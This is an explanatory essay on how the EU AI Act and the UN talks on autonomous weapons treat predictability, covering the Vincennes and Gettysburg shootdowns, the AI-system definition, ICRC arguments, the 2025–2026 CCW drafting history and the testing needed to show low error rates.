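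Requiring a person to authorise every shot doesn't remove the problem of awareness either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a ship with the Aegis air defence system, watched an Iranian airliner for about four minutes and then shot it down. Several of them believed it was descending towards them, when it was climbing. One possible reason, described in *Machine Failing*, is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing elsewhere. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received data on the wrong plane. Aegis would have been following its rules for matching tracks, but it didn't alert the crew that the number had changed.

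In December 2024 another Aegis ship, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many causes, some of them systemic. The ship's strike group had been in the Red Sea for seven days and had launched its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen only hours before. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles earlier than the crew expected. The captain believed the returning jets were more of those missiles and gave the order to fire.

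## How the EU AI Act and the UN talks on autonomous weapons treat predictability

The Patriot missile system fires according to rules that people wrote. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover it, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. A civilian machine with similar rules might also fall outside the Act, which defines AI largely by how a system is built. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, diplomats have asked what a weapon can do without a person. A machine that follows fixed written rules can therefore be too simple to meet the Act's definition of AI but still count as an autonomous weapon in the UN talks.

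### What counts as an AI system in the EU

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after it goes into use, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the important part of this definition. Recital 12, in the Act's introductory text, says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding.

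The European Commission's guidelines explain the AI Act's definition of an AI system in 12 pages. The Commission published a draft on 6 February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). The formal version, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July. Neither version is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

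Under the guidelines, "infers" refers mainly to the techniques people used to build the system. Machine learning counts, and so do "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which experts encode facts and rules and the program draws conclusions from them. A program that only carries out explicit instructions, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month, doesn't count.

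The Commission's guidelines use a minimax chess program as an example of a system outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. They list it under "classical heuristics" and note that such a program can assess positions without learning from data. By that example, Stockfish presumably came within the definition in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, although it isn't clear that the change made its moves harder to predict.

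The example is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. A few pages earlier, the European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, and minimax is a search method. It presents early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". It also says that some systems fall outside the definition partly because they have little capacity to adjust their output, although it accepts that an AI system doesn't have to adapt at all. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties responded to the draft with *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

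Suppose two banks use the same 50 yes/no questions to decide who gets a loan. The first bank found its questions by training a decision tree on past loans, while experienced loan officers wrote the second bank's. The two programs make the same decision about any given applicant, so they are equally easy to predict. But the legal definition separates them by how they were made. The first is very likely an AI system, and the second probably isn't, unless a court decides that the loan officers built an expert system.

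### The duties that rule-based systems escape

For most programs, it makes little difference whether they count as AI. The European Commission says the Act imposes no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. The Act bans a few uses, requires openness about some others, and applies most of its rules only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It would impose no duties for a chess engine even if the engine counted as an AI system.

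The EU AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to manage its risks, check the quality of any training data, keep technical records, and make the system log what it does. The company must also tell users what the system can and can't do, and make it suitably accurate and robust. Article 14 requires human oversight, so the design must let a person understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, which contributed to the Patriot shootdowns.

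Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

If the second bank's program isn't AI, none of these rules apply to it, but other laws still do. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, however the machine works. Where the law allows such decisions, the person affected can usually ask for human review. Trading firms must have kill switches for rule-based algorithms as well as learned ones. Safety laws for machinery, medical devices and aircraft also cover ordinary software. A new product liability directive lets people claim compensation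 for harm caused by defective software in products sold after 9 December 2026.

There are good reasons to leave written rules out of the Act. Without some exclusion, it could cover nearly every program that does anything automatically, including payroll software. Some of its duties would make no sense for written rules, which have no training data to check. Errors in written rules are also easier to trace. If the second bank wrongly refuses somebody a loan, an employee can find the question that caused the refusal and change it. Investigators were able to explain the failures at Knight Capital and Amazon step by step, which might not have been possible if a neural network had caused them.

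But in both cases the explanation came after the damage. The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a classification based on written criteria, so automation bias can occur without machine learning. A supervisor may therefore need some of the same help with a large set of written rules as with a learned model.

The gap is probably small in trading and aviation, where other laws already require testing and controls. It is wider for a program that ranks job applicants using several hundred written rules. An applicant may be able to demand human review, but the AI Act wouldn't require the program's makers to keep logs or design it so that a supervisor can understand it. A court could narrow this gap by treating the program as AI, because Recital 12 contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems". Several hundred interacting rules aren't obviously simple, and the guidelines already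 treat some expert systems as AI. However, the guidelines don't specify how many rules, or how much interaction between them, would make a program count as AI.

### The ICRC's case against unpredictable weapons

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, its sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon doesn't have to use AI. The definition covers mines, some loitering munitions and the guns that automatically defend ships against missiles.

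The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its legal argument on an existing rule of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Nobody can aim such weapons at a specific military target, or nobody can limit their effects as the law requires. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose exactly what it will hit, or when or where, so they can direct it only if they know how it will respond to whatever it encounters. If its design prevents them from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC concludes that such a weapon is already unlawful and wants a treaty to prohibit it explicitly.

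The ICRC is concerned mainly with machine learning, especially weapons whose behaviour can change after an attack has begun. It also doubts that a commander could lawfully use a complex swarm whose behaviour can be forecast only as probabilities. This goes too far as stated, because artillery crews also know only the probability that a shell will land in a particular place, and few people consider artillery inherently indiscriminate. However, an artillery crew knows how widely shells scatter around the point it has chosen, while the probabilities for a swarm depend on guesses about what it will encounter.

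A weapon with fixed rules can pass this test of its design and still hit the wrong person, as a landmine can. The ICRC therefore also demands that the commander assess every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and period in which it will be active, allowing for any change they could reasonably foresee. The commander has to do this before activating the weapon, because that is the only time people can make legal judgements about its strikes. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits.

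As one of these limits, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that autonomous weapons attack only things that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and missiles, because other objects can more easily stop being lawful targets. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. Such a bus may be a lawful target when a commander activates the weapon at nine o'clock, but full of civilians when the weapon strikes at noon. A warship is much less likely to change its status in three hours. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds.

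In 2016 Wallach proposed making predictability the test for autonomous weapons. The advantage is that diplomats can apply the same test to a mine, a Patriot battery and a neural network without agreeing on what AI is. He also sensibly asked for a separate definition of risk. Suppose two weapons each do something unexpected once in 1,000 uses, but one fires a net at small drones and the other carries a large warhead. They are equally unpredictable, but few people would apply the same limit to both. The test only works, however, if states agree on what people must be able to predict and how well, and in 2026 they tried and failed to write a requirement of this kind.

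### How predictability disappeared from the UN text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on elements of a possible agreement. The group decided by consensus, so any member could block the text.

The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. People must be able to switch it off in time, and the weapon must not significantly change its own mission. But the words "predictable"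 and "reliable" don't appear. They returned in the summer and then disappeared again:

| Date | What happened to the wording |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | The draft doesn't mention predictability or reliability |
| 28 January 2026 | Participants in a consultation complain that earlier wording on both is missing |
| 7 July | The draft final report requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
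| Early August | The chair suggests removing "adequate" and requiring the weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable |
| 3 September | A revised draft keeps the paragraph and tries to clarify the terms |
| 4 September | The group adopts a report without any of the four terms |

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes the January complaints. In March the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore the terms, because people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without them.

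The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts, records the arguments in the final week. Russia objected that it didn't know exactly what the terms meant or how states would apply them, though it offered to help define them. Pakistan then defended all four terms. It argued that a commander can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability), and that this judgement is useful only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). It added that investigators can hold somebody responsible afterwards only if they can trace and explain what the weapon did.

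States that supported the paragraph disagreed about how much predictability to require. The chair had removed "adequate" because he found it ambiguous. Australia and Singapore asked at a later meeting to restore a qualifier, either "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain preferred "sufficiently", according to the United Nations transcript. Britain also said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with many drones, thought the requirement was common sense, since anyone responsible for such a weapon would want it to be predictable and reliable.

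States also disagreed about testing. Mexico and Australia wanted the text to ask for "realistic" simulations, and Ukraine said simulations had to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain asked whether simulations were necessary in every case. The chair explained that the group had chosen simulations so that states wouldn't use battlefields as testing grounds.

According to the United Nations transcripts, the chair kept the disputed paragraph on 3 September because it was very important to many delegations, and on 4 September he suspended the meeting, stopped the clock and asked everyone to return at 7:30 p.m. The talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date of adoption is the 4th. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version contains none of the four terms and that Russia,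 the United States and others weakened the text by insisting on changes.

The adopted report still affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law. It also describes autonomous weapons broadly. Before the adoption, the chair recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. On that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew has it in semi-automatic mode.

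The following week, the chair said that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This requirement may replace part of what the group removed, because it is hard to understand likely effects without forecasting them. But it is easier to satisfy, since even a soldier burying a landmine could claim to understand its likely effects.

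### The states that consider existing law sufficient

Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. During the final week, the United States had objected to a new ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate, because it thought existing prohibitions covered such weapons. Both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

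Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal duties. It also said that nobody should read the report as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Such control can be difficult in practice, since a Patriot crew facing several missiles at once may have only a few seconds for each.

The ICRC agrees with part of this argument, because it derives its own rule on unpredictable weapons from existing law. If using a weapon amounts to blind firing, it is already illegal. The disagreement is partly about whether states will interpret that law the same way without a treaty. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches", and the debate over the four terms supports its concern. But copying undefined terms into a treaty wouldn't solve the problem, so Russia's request for definitions was reasonable, whatever its motives.

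The argument that existing law already applies also doesn't answer the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC presents the ban as an addition to that law. States that oppose the ban therefore need to show that it is unnecessary or harmful.

By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that support had grown from over 40 states to over 70 at the March session. But under the consensus rule, a majority couldn't start negotiations on its own.

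The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on the 21st. The conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

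The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The conference president said that the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. The new group will therefore probably have to return to predictability, whether or not it uses that word.

### What would count as proof of predictability

To test whether a machine is predictable, people need to decide what they must be able to forecast, under what conditions, and what evidence is enough. The AI Act and the proposals on weapons answer these questions only in part:

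| Source | What people must understand or foresee | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's abilities and limits | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Testing, and accuracy figures from the provider |
| ICRC | Every strike the weapon might make | The whole area and period of use | Legal review and realistic, varied tests |
| UN draft, December 2025 | The weapon's effects, "adequately" | Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks | Legal review and tests, including realistic simulations |

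The December draft suggests that the standard for autonomous weapons should be an outcome-level forecast that holds within set limits. For example, a commander might need to show that for the next ten minutes a battery will fire only inside a certain zone and only at incoming missiles. Requiring action-level prediction would ban all autonomous weapons, including the C-RAM system that shoots down mortar shells over military bases, because the user doesn't know which object will trigger the weapon. It would be too weak to require only that the user know the weapon's rules, since even a landmine would meet that standard.

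Engineers might prove part of that forecast from the code, namely that the battery never fires outside the zone or after the ten minutes are up, provided that its clock and position readings are correct. They would have to test whether the objects it classifies as missiles really are missiles, because they couldn't prove that from the code.

The amount of testing a weapon needs depends on how many objects it will meet. Suppose it wrongly attacks one harmless object in every 1,000 it meets. If it meets ten during a short mission, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 1 per cent. If it stays active for longer and meets 1,000, the chance is about 63 per cent. To bring the longer mission back down to 1 per cent, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a mistake. If a commander limits the mission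 to ten encounters, about 3,000 are enough to show the same 1 per cent risk.

These figures mean little if the tests don't resemble actual use, so the dispute over the word "realistic" mattered. Patriot radars produced false missile tracks when several stood close together. Engineers who simulated one radar at a time could have run 300,000 tests without seeing a false track. States would also have to decide whether a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful attack is acceptable, and the December draft gives no figure.

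The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are. This figure measures reliability, and the supervisor of a lending program could know it and still be unable to predict which applicants the program will refuse. A property that holds for every applicant might help the supervisor more, for example that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal when everything else stays the same.

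Because there are only 50 yes/no questions, software could quickly check this property at either bank by comparing the paths through them. The same check might take far too long for a large neural network. Written rules therefore have an advantage if somebody runs the check, but the AI Act wouldn't require the second bank to run it.
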